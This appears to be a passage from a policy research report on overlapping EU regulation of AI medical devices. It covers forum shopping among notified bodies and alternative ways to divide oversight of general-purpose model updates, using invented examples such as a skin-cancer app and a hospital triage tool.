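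Defenders of overlapping institutions reply that a single, comprehensive institution is often unavailable. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that loosely linked institutions can adapt more easily to different problems and to new knowledge. States can make progress on one issue while still disagreeing about another. This argument works well for climate policy, where governments had failed for years to agree on one strong treaty, but it is weaker for the EU, where Parliament and the Council have already passed a comprehensive law.

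Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, makes a more general case for duplication. Engineers add backup systems because any single part can fail, and Landau thought public administration should do the same. Suppose a check misses 10% of dangerous devices. If a second check is as good and its errors are independent of the first check's, the two together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second check misses half of what the first missed, perhaps because both rely on the same test data, together they miss 5%, and if both make the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing.

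A second check also blocks more safe products. If a maker needs approval from two assessors, and each wrongly refuses 5% of safe devices independently of the other, 9.75% of safe devices fail to get approval. Patients then wait longer for some treatments that work.

AI medical devices get less redundancy from having two laws than one might expect. Because one notified body checks both sets of requirements, an error in its reading of the test data can affect both conclusions. There is no backup for a harm that only one law covers, such as the rejected photographs. Merging the assessments is still sensible, since two full reviews would be expensive and notified bodies are scarce. But it leaves independent checking mainly to market surveillance, researchers and courts, who usually act after the device is in use.

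### Agencies that share regulatory space within one state

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) study overlap among agencies in the United States, where the agencies have common superiors. Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or connected powers and rarely reorganizes them afterwards. Freeman and Rossi recommend coordinating agencies rather than merging them, because a merger can destroy expertise and useful competition. They discuss tools such as duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and supervision by the president's office.

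Cars are one of their main examples. The transport department sets fuel economy standards to save energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates air pollution. In 2007, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the department's role prevented the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases from cars, and saw no reason why the two agencies could not avoid inconsistency. In 2010, the agencies issued a joint rule so that manufacturers could design one fleet that met both sets of standards.

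This case is a better model for the AI Act and device law than most international cases, because two authorities with different purposes regulated the same product and coordinated in binding rules. The EU's joint guidance on AI devices is similar but not binding. But the harms were easier to combine in this case. A car that burns less fuel saves energy and emits less carbon dioxide, so most changes served both agencies. Raising the skin-cancer app's detection rate does not necessarily reduce the number of photographs it rejects. If the maker lowered the quality threshold for photographs, the app would reject fewer but might miss more cancers.

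### How scholars have applied this research to AI

Cihon and colleagues asked whether one central institution should govern AI worldwide. They concluded that a well-designed one could reduce costs, coordinate policy and deter forum shopping, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. Central institutions also tend to be slow. Nineteen countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the trade round that began in 1986. Cihon and colleagues recommended first monitoring existing institutions to see whether their rules contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to.

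Those questions also apply well to the AI Act and the MDR. The official comparisons have found no clear contradictions between them, and the joint guidance is evidence of coordination. The record on gaps is much weaker, since nobody has to test the class I speech app for unequal treatment.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study of an organisation proposed by China, summarises a 2025 mapping of the field by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg. The mapping covered more than a hundred institutions and found that they had no hierarchy, were concentrated in Europe and differed only weakly in function, so no clear division of labour had yet emerged. Guey and colleagues also coded fifteen AI governance instruments and found that Western ones emphasised rights and safety, while the China-led and BRICS ones emphasised sovereignty and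 development. The coding depends on the researchers' judgement, and they had not yet tested whether other coders would agree.

These maps mostly compare AI institutions with one another, so they show little about how an AI authority and a medical device authority treat the same product, which is where the EU's conflicts arise. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the regime complex framework describes the rules for commercial AI reasonably well, including the EU AI Act and technical standards, but fits the governance of artificial general intelligence poorly. That supports using the framework for AI in medical devices, although the argument is conceptual and does not test any predictions.

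*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) is more optimistic about networks of institutions. It relies on Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, in which public bodies and private users governed a shared resource together. The comparison is limited for AI devices because a patient cannot see that an app works better for others, whereas people who fish the same waters can often see when someone takes too much.

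In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book by Matthijs Maas, Chesterman (2026) objects that debates about institutional design pay too little attention to power. A few companies make many of the decisions about the most advanced AI, such as what to build and when to release it. Chesterman also suggests that existing human rights norms and product liability laws can deal with bias and ordinary safety problems, if authorities make sure they apply. These can address many harms after they happen, but they do not help where nobody has to check for discrimination before sale, as with medical devices in Colorado.

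### Which predictions survive inside a legal system?

Alter and Raustiala consider the absence of hierarchy the key feature of a regime complex. They accept that the concept can apply within a state, but say that courts, legislatures and elections make it far easier to align rules there. The EU has such institutions too, and Parliament and the Council substantially amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. By comparison, states took decades to align their rules on hydrofluorocarbons.

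| Expected effect | Possible counterpart in the EU | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rules that people settle in practice | "Acceptable" risk in Article 9 of the AI Act | Well, until a court or legislator decides |
| Forum shopping | Choice of notified body, member state or product category | The opportunity exists, but nobody knows how often makers use it |
| Regime shifting | Efforts to move devices to Section B through the revision of device law | Partly, because the same legislators decide on both laws |
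| Strategic inconsistency | No clear case | Poorly |
| Division of labour | Separate reporting of harm to health and to rights | Well, but by design and not through competition |
| Deference | The equivalence test | Well, with legal conditions |
| Advantage for powerful actors | Large makers can afford specialists in both laws | Plausible, but unmeasured |

The prediction about broad wording holds up best. Raustiala and Victor observed that negotiations with a credible political deadline tended to produce agreements that covered up disagreements. Parliament and the Council faced such a deadline when they amended the AI Act in 2026, and they left the Commission to decide when sectoral law is equivalent and what form AI duties should take for machinery. Notified bodies and manufacturers will have to interpret much of the rest.

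Courts have a limited effect on this because they decide only the cases that reach them. Lidl had good reason to litigate over a €1 million fine, and its case clarified how food law relates to consumer law. A person whose photograph the skin-cancer app rejects has lost perhaps half a day, and may never learn that the app accepts other people's photographs more often. A legal hierarchy is therefore likely to resolve contradictory duties much faster than it closes gaps. Companies notice contradictions and can afford lawyers, while the people affected by a gap are scattered and often unaware of it. Legislators can close gaps without waiting for a lawsuit, but only if they hear about them.

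The prediction of regime shifting holds in a weaker form. The attempt to move medical devices to Section B failed in the negotiations on the AI Act but continued in the revision of device law, which a different committee handles. But the Commission had proposed the revision before those negotiations failed, so the sequence does not prove that industry turned to a second venue because it had lost in the first. Two departments of the Commission had also taken different positions on moving devices to Section B, much as ministries of the same government did in the plant case.

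Strategic inconsistency applies poorly to the EU because lawmakers there have less reason to create conflicting rules. A state that cannot change TRIPS may gain from creating a conflicting rule elsewhere, since nobody can simply overrule it. In the EU, a majority in Parliament and the Council that dislikes an AI Act duty can amend it directly. A minority could still insert a conflicting clause in a sectoral law to force a later debate, but there is no good evidence that anyone has done so here.

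Deference between institutions is common, and the EU controls it more strictly than most international organisations do. The EU's equivalence test requires a comparison of protection levels, whereas Colorado accepts federal oversight of devices without one. Pratt finds that weaker organisations defer to stronger ones, which is a risk in both the EU and Colorado. An AI authority with a small staff may be inclined to accept an established device regulator's judgement, even on discrimination, where the device regulator has less experience.

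*The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that the effects of overlap depend on why actors start open conflicts over it. A patient group that challenges a weak equivalence decision could improve protection, whereas a company that challenges a duty only to delay it probably would not. Both could use the same legal inconsistency, so the number of disputes alone would not show whether the overlap does harm.

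### Do manufacturers shop for lenient notified bodies?

A device maker can choose any suitable notified body in the EU and pays for the assessment. It may have legitimate reasons for its choice, such as speed, low price, proximity or expertise in its technology, but it may also want a body that asks fewer questions. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, so forum shopping is hard to measure.

The breast implant scandal is the usual example of failed checks. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and design. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and PIP concealed the industrial silicone. French authorities stopped sales in 2010, after women around the world had received hundreds of thousands of implants. In *Schmitt*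 (2017), the CJEU held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits or examine devices, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

The PIP case is strong evidence that announced visits can miss fraud, but weak evidence of forum shopping, because no public evidence shows that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland in the hope of lenient treatment. A different notified body working under the same rules might also have missed the fraud.

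In 2012, the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the choice of notified body more directly in an undercover investigation. Reporters invented a manufacturer and a metal hip implant whose design resembled models already withdrawn over safety problems, and approached several notified bodies. One in Slovakia was prepared to approve the design. This suggests that a determined company could find a lenient assessor at the time, but it does not show how many real companies looked for one, and the fake implant never went on sale.

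The EU then made this kind of shopping harder. From 2013, experts from other member states and the Commission helped assess notified bodies, and notified bodies began auditing manufacturers unannounced. The MDR requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Under Article 53, a manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. These rules are aimed at companies that apply to one body after another until one agrees. They also cover AI medical devices.

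A shortage of notified bodies may have reduced shopping for lenient ones even more. Many bodies left the market or had to wait for a new designation under the MDR, and manufacturers complained of long delays. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices, partly because notified bodies had too little capacity. A manufacturer that has to wait more than a year for an assessment will often take whichever body has room. If only a few bodies obtain a designation for AI in 2028, manufacturers of AI devices will have little choice either. More bodies would shorten the wait but also make it easier to find a lenient one.

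The best evidence on assessors who depend on their customers comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and checked by others who repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced their pollution.

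The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the free choice of auditor mattered by itself. Notified bodies also face closer supervision than those auditors did. Still, the experiment is a reason to take seriously the risk that letting manufacturers choose their notified body leads to leniency. Bias checks are more vulnerable to leniency than pollution measurements are. A second assessor can repeat a pollution measurement and compare it with a fixed limit, but the AI Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable bias. One notified body could accept an average detection rate while another insisted on results for each skin tone, and both could claim to have applied Article 9.

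No study seems to link applications, refusals and changes of notified body to later recalls or injuries. The EU's device database, Eudamed, is meant to hold information on certificates that notified bodies have issued, refused or withdrawn, which could make such a study possible. Researchers would still have to distinguish makers seeking a lenient body from makers seeking a fast one. They could check whether makers whose applications were refused move to bodies with unusually high approval rates, and whether those makers' devices later cause more harm than others. There will be no data on AI duties until notified bodies start to apply them.

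### Choice of member state and product category

A manufacturer can use a notified body in another country without moving there, so the choice of member state matters less than the choice of body. The member state can still matter for classification, because under Article 51 of the MDR, if a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the authority in the country where the manufacturer has its registered office decides. If two national authorities interpret Rule 11 differently, the location of that office could determine whether the manufacturer has to check for bias. There are no public figures on how often authorities settle such disputes, or on how many companies chose their location for this reason. Tax, staff and existing offices usually matter far more to that choice.

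The evidence that the choice of product category matters is firmer. *Laboratoires Lyocentre* (2013) concerned a vaginal capsule containing live bacteria that its maker had sold in Finland as a medical device. The Finnish authority decided that it was a medicine, which must meet stricter requirements, although other member states treated it as a device. The CJEU held that member states could classify the same product differently. For some years at least, a company could therefore sell one product under two safety regimes, depending on the country.

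Cranberry products for urinary infections raised a similar question. Several makers sold them as medical devices until the Commission decided in 2017 that products whose main effect comes from certain plant compounds did not qualify. That decision settled the category for every member state, whereas a regime complex has no central authority to make such a decision. The makers may have sincerely believed that their products worked mechanically, as devices do, and a company that picks the more lenient of two defensible categories is not necessarily evading the law.

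Software makers have a similar choice: they can declare a medical purpose or describe an app as a wellness product. The choice is easier for them than for capsule makers, who have to explain how a substance works in the body, because much the same program can fit either description. We lack a comparison of products that do the same thing under different labels. Researchers could give the same test cases to declared medical devices and to wellness apps, then compare their error rates and the differences between groups of users. If the wellness apps did worse, that would show how much the choice of category harms patients, though it would not prove that the makers chose the label to avoid the rules.

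## How could responsibility for general-purpose models in regulated sectors be divided?

A legislature could give all responsibility for general-purpose models in a regulated sector to the sector's authority or to an AI authority. It could also divide responsibility by type of harm or by layer of the product, or require one joint assessment under both the AI rules and the sectoral law. EU law already contains parts of most of these designs.

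| Design | Who must prevent which harm | What information must pass | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector's authority alone | The product maker, for every harm that sectoral law covers | Facts about the model, from its developer to the sector's authority | Nobody looks for harms outside the sector's tradition |
| AI authority alone | The developer and the product maker, for all harms | Clinical evidence, from the sector to the AI authority | A slow central office that lacks medical expertise |
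| By type of harm | The product maker, for health under one authority and for rights under another | Test results and incident reports, in both directions | Each authority leaves a mixed harm to the other |
| By layer | The developer for the model, the product maker for its use | Notice of updates and known weaknesses, from developer to maker and between authorities | Faults that arise where the layers meet |
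| One joint assessment | The product maker, for all harms, before one assessor | Complete test data, to the assessor | One mistake affects both conclusions |

The main question with the skin-cancer app is whether anyone has to look for unequal treatment. With a hospital assistant built on another company's model, there is also the question of who notices when the supplier changes that model.

### A model update, step by step

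Suppose Birch's hospital tool, built on Alder's model, also flags patients who need urgent treatment, and a notified body has certified it under both laws. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the FDA cleared a comparable product in December 2025. Its maker, UpDoc, describes it as the first medical device software to use language models that deal directly with patients.

Alder then changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the model behind the name customers use stays the same, but the supplier changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the supplier replaces or removes the model itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that neither has to leave a visible trace in Birch's own code.

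Birch may not learn of the change from Alder. The AI Act requires a written agreement between them, and in July 2026 the European Union added fines for suppliers and providers who breach this duty. However, the article that sets out the duty does not expressly require notice of updates. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their models. Five documented a way to stay on a fixed version, and two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the safety report. One researcher did the scoring, and the study covered only public documents, so a large customer with a private contract may learn more than it found.

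A fixed version also protects Birch only until the supplier retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. So the time Birch has to prepare can depend on where it buys access.

Birch then has to retest its tool. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies in Birch's position keep a set of tests for each kind of risk and review an update whenever a result falls below an agreed threshold. In this invented example, Birch runs 1,000 records of urgent cases through the old and new versions.

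| | Urgent cases | Flagged before the update | Flagged after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who spoke through an interpreter | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
| Other patients | 950 | 875 (92.1%) | 890 (93.7%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 925 (92.5%) |

As with the skin-cancer app, the update would pass a 90% threshold applied to the average but fail the same threshold applied to each group.

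Birch could then return to the old version, if Alder still offers it, or suspend the tool. Hospitals could stop using it, the notified body could suspend the tool's certificate, and a national authority could order Birch to withdraw it. The Commission can restrict the general-purpose model, but a fault in one hospital tool would probably not justify that.

### The sector's authority decides alone

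Under this design, the device regulator would deal with every harm from Birch's tool, and Birch would have only one authority to satisfy. Sector-only rules are fairly common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 25 of the 101 instruments it examined governed a single sector, and that these came from ten of the twenty jurisdictions.

The FDA has published the most detailed recent ideas on how a sectoral regulator could divide responsibility. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper requesting comments, not even draft guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, whoever developed the model inside it. Covington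 adds that formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA suggests voluntary "master files" to give reviewers some knowledge of the model. Alder would send the agency confidential information about the model, and Birch could refer to it in its application without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel-capsule manufacturer that shows its recipe to the regulator but not to the drug companies that buy the capsules. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a file could include known failure modes, results for patient subgroups and commitments about updates. The file would not clear the model for any medical use.

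After an update, Birch would repeat the tests it ran before sale and compare the results. The next step is not settled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes to other companies' models. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees a deeper problem because US quality rules require new checks when a maker changes its design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of its ideas on monitoring after sale.

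A master file would help with Birch's tool only if Alder chose to submit one and kept it up to date. Alder has a commercial reason to do so if many device makers want to use its model, but less reason if medicine is a small part of its business.

A device regulator would probably act on the cancers that the skin-cancer app misses. When the app rejects photographs of dark skin without endangering anyone, the regulator could do little about it unless legislators first widened the definition of harm in device law.

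Sector authorities also lack the legal power and the capacity to consider risks beyond their own field, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Alder's model might run in a bank's loan software and a railway's planning tool as well. Defenders can reply that patients are harmed by the finished tool, which the device regulator can stop without understanding the model. That is a good answer for Birch's patients, but stopping the tool would not warn the bank that uses the same model.

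### The AI authority decides alone

An AI authority could question Alder directly and see the same fault appear in several sectors. It would also have a clear duty to examine both of the skin-cancer app's faults, since the AI Act covers health and rights. The EU already uses a small version of this design. When a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs outside assessment, the July 2026 amendment makes the Office responsible for that assessment before the system is sold. The Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf.

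A central AI authority would have difficulty covering the expertise each sector requires. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems are poor targets for regulation because the only features they share tend to be technical ones, such as model size, that do not correspond to particular uses. Knowing how much computation went into Alder's model would not help an official decide whether missing 8% of urgent cases is acceptable. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) considers one central regulator for every sector impractical because healthcare and telecommunications need different assessments. Supporters of a central authority can answer that it could hire or commission medical experts, as the Commission will with notified bodies. But if it followed their advice on every clinical question, the sector's experts would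 in practice still be making the decisions.

EU data protection law is a precedent for concentrating decisions in one authority. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case and drafts the decision. The other national authorities can object, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, settles any dispute they cannot resolve.

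| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New cross-border cases in the EDPB's register | 350 | 414 |
| Procedures under the lead-authority system | 982 | 1,299 |
| Binding decisions by the EDPB | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 case figures come from the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which adds that 572 of that year's procedures (44%) led to final decisions. The comparison with 2024 comes from McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, which reports that the EDPB sees the absence of binding decisions as progress towards consensus. This is plausible, but authorities may also avoid objecting because disputes take time. These figures don't measure how well the decisions protected people.

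The system also depends heavily on one country. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* reports that Ireland, where many large technology companies have their EU headquarters, has issued the most fines, about €4 billion since 2018. They include €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023. The Irish authority had proposed no fine in that case, but the EDPB required one after other authorities objected. Critics complained for years about delays, and in 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations.

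This experience supports giving other authorities a formal right to object. It is weaker evidence that an AI authority could handle medicine, because data protection authorities all apply the same law to the same kinds of harm.

### Responsibility divided by type of harm

The EU already divides incident reports on medical devices between authorities, sending harm to health to one and breaches of rights to another. A full version of this division would also cover checks before sale and the power to stop a product. The device authority would deal with cancers that the skin-cancer app misses, and the AI authority would deal with photographs it rejects. Unlike sector-only control, this would make someone clearly responsible for the rejected photographs.

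The two authorities could still disagree about the remedy, since accepting more photographs could mean missing more cancers. Someone would have to decide between them, perhaps under a rule that no remedy may take effect until both authorities have seen test results for each group.

Responsibility for Birch's update is harder to divide. When the tool overlooks 15 of 50 urgent cases among patients with interpreters, unequal treatment harms those patients' health. The device authority might consider this a bias problem, while the AI authority might consider it a clinical one. Birch also has to report the fault before anyone knows what kind of harm it will turn out to be.

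The law could let the authorities' duties overlap for mixed harms. Whichever authority received a report would have to forward it to the other, and either could suspend the tool. The EU has taken a modest step in this direction by requiring market surveillance authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights to exchange information and assist each other. There is no useful record of how well the divided reporting works, because the high-risk rules behind it do not apply yet.

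### Responsibility divided by layer

The developer could be responsible for the model and the product maker for its use. McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, propose a matching division between authorities. Sector regulators would supervise specific products, including those built on general-purpose models. National AI regulators would supervise direct uses of the models, look for failures that could affect several sectors, and share knowledge with sector regulators. Sector regulators would report problems of wider concern to the national AI regulators.

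The AI Act partly follows this pattern by setting separate duties for models and for high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the case of a company whose diagnostic product uses a general-purpose model to draft reports. According to the book, the Act's demands are manageable for a company that has already done the work for the MDR, but this assumes that the model's supplier provides what the company needs.

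For updates, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- A large change in the model's capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation.
- A change to parts around the model, such as filters or hidden instructions, would require the supplier to disclose it within a fixed time.

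Under such rules, Alder would tell Birch about the update and retest the model, and Birch would retest the tool. Alder's tests might miss the fault, because general test prompts may include few hospital records and even fewer from patients with interpreters. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that suppliers could tune their models to the tests the rules use. Still, Birch would know from the notice when to run its own tests. Notice would also make advance approval of changes more realistic. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* notes that such approval depends on a documented update process, which suppliers of closed, hosted models often do not reveal.

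#### The precedent of devices that contain a drug

The EU has long divided responsibility by component for devices that contain a medicine. The European Medicines Agency's *Medical devices with an ancillary medicinal substance* lists drug-releasing stents and bone cement with an antibiotic as examples. A notified body assesses the device but must ask a medicines authority for an opinion on the drug. If the opinion is unfavourable, the notified body should not issue the certificate, according to the consultancy I3CGlobal.

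The manufacturer must also inform the notified body before changing the drug or how it is made, and the notified body then asks the medicines authority whether the drug would still be as safe and of the same quality. If the EU treated Alder's model like the drug, Birch could not switch to a new version until an AI authority had given its opinion.

This would be safer for patients but slow. RegDesk's *Scope of the MDCG Guidance* says authorities have 210 days to give a first opinion and 60 days to give a supplementary one. The EMA also wants at least six months' notice before an initial application. By contrast, Abraham and Bucknall found that one DeepSeek model name had pointed to ten documented releases within nineteen months, or about one every two months. An authority that took 60 days to review each release would finish at about the time the next one arrived.

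The EMA publishes assessment reports on individual opinions, but there seem to be no overall figures on how many consultations end unfavourably or how long they take in practice. The precedent therefore shows that two authorities can divide responsibility for one product and each have a veto, but not how much harm this prevents. The arrangement also relies on the drug staying the same between approved changes. Birch would need a similar guarantee from Alder. This seems technically possible, since Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its content and keeps older versions available.

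#### Faults between the layers

Critics of division by layer can point out that a fault may arise from both layers together. Alder's new model might follow instructions more literally, which most customers want, while Birch's instructions might be badly worded for translated notes. Each company could then blame the other. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* makes the related point that risk management under the MDR starts from a defined purpose, which fits poorly with a model that keeps its general abilities after a company adapts it to one medical task.

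Under the FDA's principle, Birch remains responsible for the finished tool whatever Alder owes it, and must keep the tool off the market if it cannot show that the tool is safe. This prevents a gap in protection for patients, but it places the risk on the company that knows less about the model and often has less bargaining power.

Dividing responsibility by layer adds very little for the skin-cancer app if its maker also trained the model, because one company is then responsible for both layers. Nobody would be responsible for dealing with the rejected photographs, still, unless the duties for use expressly included equal treatment.

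### One joint assessment

For medical devices, the EU has largely chosen this design for checks before sale, since one notified body will check compliance with both laws. The skin-cancer app's maker would submit one set of test results, and the assessor would have to consider both missed cancers and rejected photographs. The assessor could also notice that fixing one fault might worsen the other, which separate authorities could easily overlook.

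A joint assessment is weaker after an update, because the certificate describes the tool as it was when assessed. If Alder's update falls outside the changes the notified body approved in advance, Birch has to retest and go back for approval. But the notified body has no direct relationship with Alder, so it usually learns of the update only if Birch does.

With a single assessor, no one else would catch a mistake about discrimination, but a second full assessment would be expensive. A cheaper safeguard, modelled on the procedure for drugs, would require the notified body to ask an equality authority for an opinion on the results for each group. This would still take time, and equality authorities would need staff who understand medical tests.

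Joint standards for the AI Act and product law could make assessors' decisions more consistent, for example by specifying how many patients from each group a test must include. The Commission must request these standards "without undue delay" under the amended Article 40(2) of the AI Act, but none appears to exist yet. According to the Union's recitals, they should build on harmonised standards already published under each law. Joint work could therefore begin with quality management, where both the AI Act and device law already have one. Joint standards on data and risk, which matter more for both cases, have to wait for the delayed AI standards.

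### How the designs handle the update

| Design | Who learns of the update? | Who retests? | Who can stop the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector's authority alone | Birch, by contract or through its own tests | Birch | The device authority |
| AI authority alone | The AI authority and Birch, if Alder must report updates | Alder and Birch | The AI authority |
| By type of harm | Birch, which then informs both authorities | Birch, for health and for equal treatment | Either authority |
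| By layer | Birch and the AI authority, from Alder | Alder tests the model, Birch the tool | The device authority; the AI authority can act against the model |
| One joint assessment | Birch, which then informs the notified body | Birch, with a review by the notified body if necessary | The notified body, by suspending the certificate, or a national authority |

Under every design, Birch has to retest the tool, because no one else has both the finished product and suitable patient records. The designs differ mainly in whether Birch knows that a retest is needed. Alder has a duty to announce the change only if an AI authority has power over it or responsibility is divided by layer. Legislators could add this duty to any of the other designs without changing which authority decides.

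For the skin-cancer app, notice from a supplier hardly matters because the app's maker controls every update. But someone must have an explicit duty to compare how well it works for different groups, even when nobody's health is in danger. An AI authority, a division of responsibility by type of harm and a joint assessment all provide for this, as long as the law that the authority or assessor applies keeps the rights requirements.

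The EU could also combine these designs by keeping its joint assessment before sale and requiring model developers to give notice of updates afterwards, with a short waiting period in which the old version stays available. Device makers would benefit most from a long period, but developers would have to pay to run several versions at once, and a long wait would put patients at risk if the update fixed a dangerous fault. No published trial seems to have compared different notice periods for medical products, so there is little evidence on how long the period should be.
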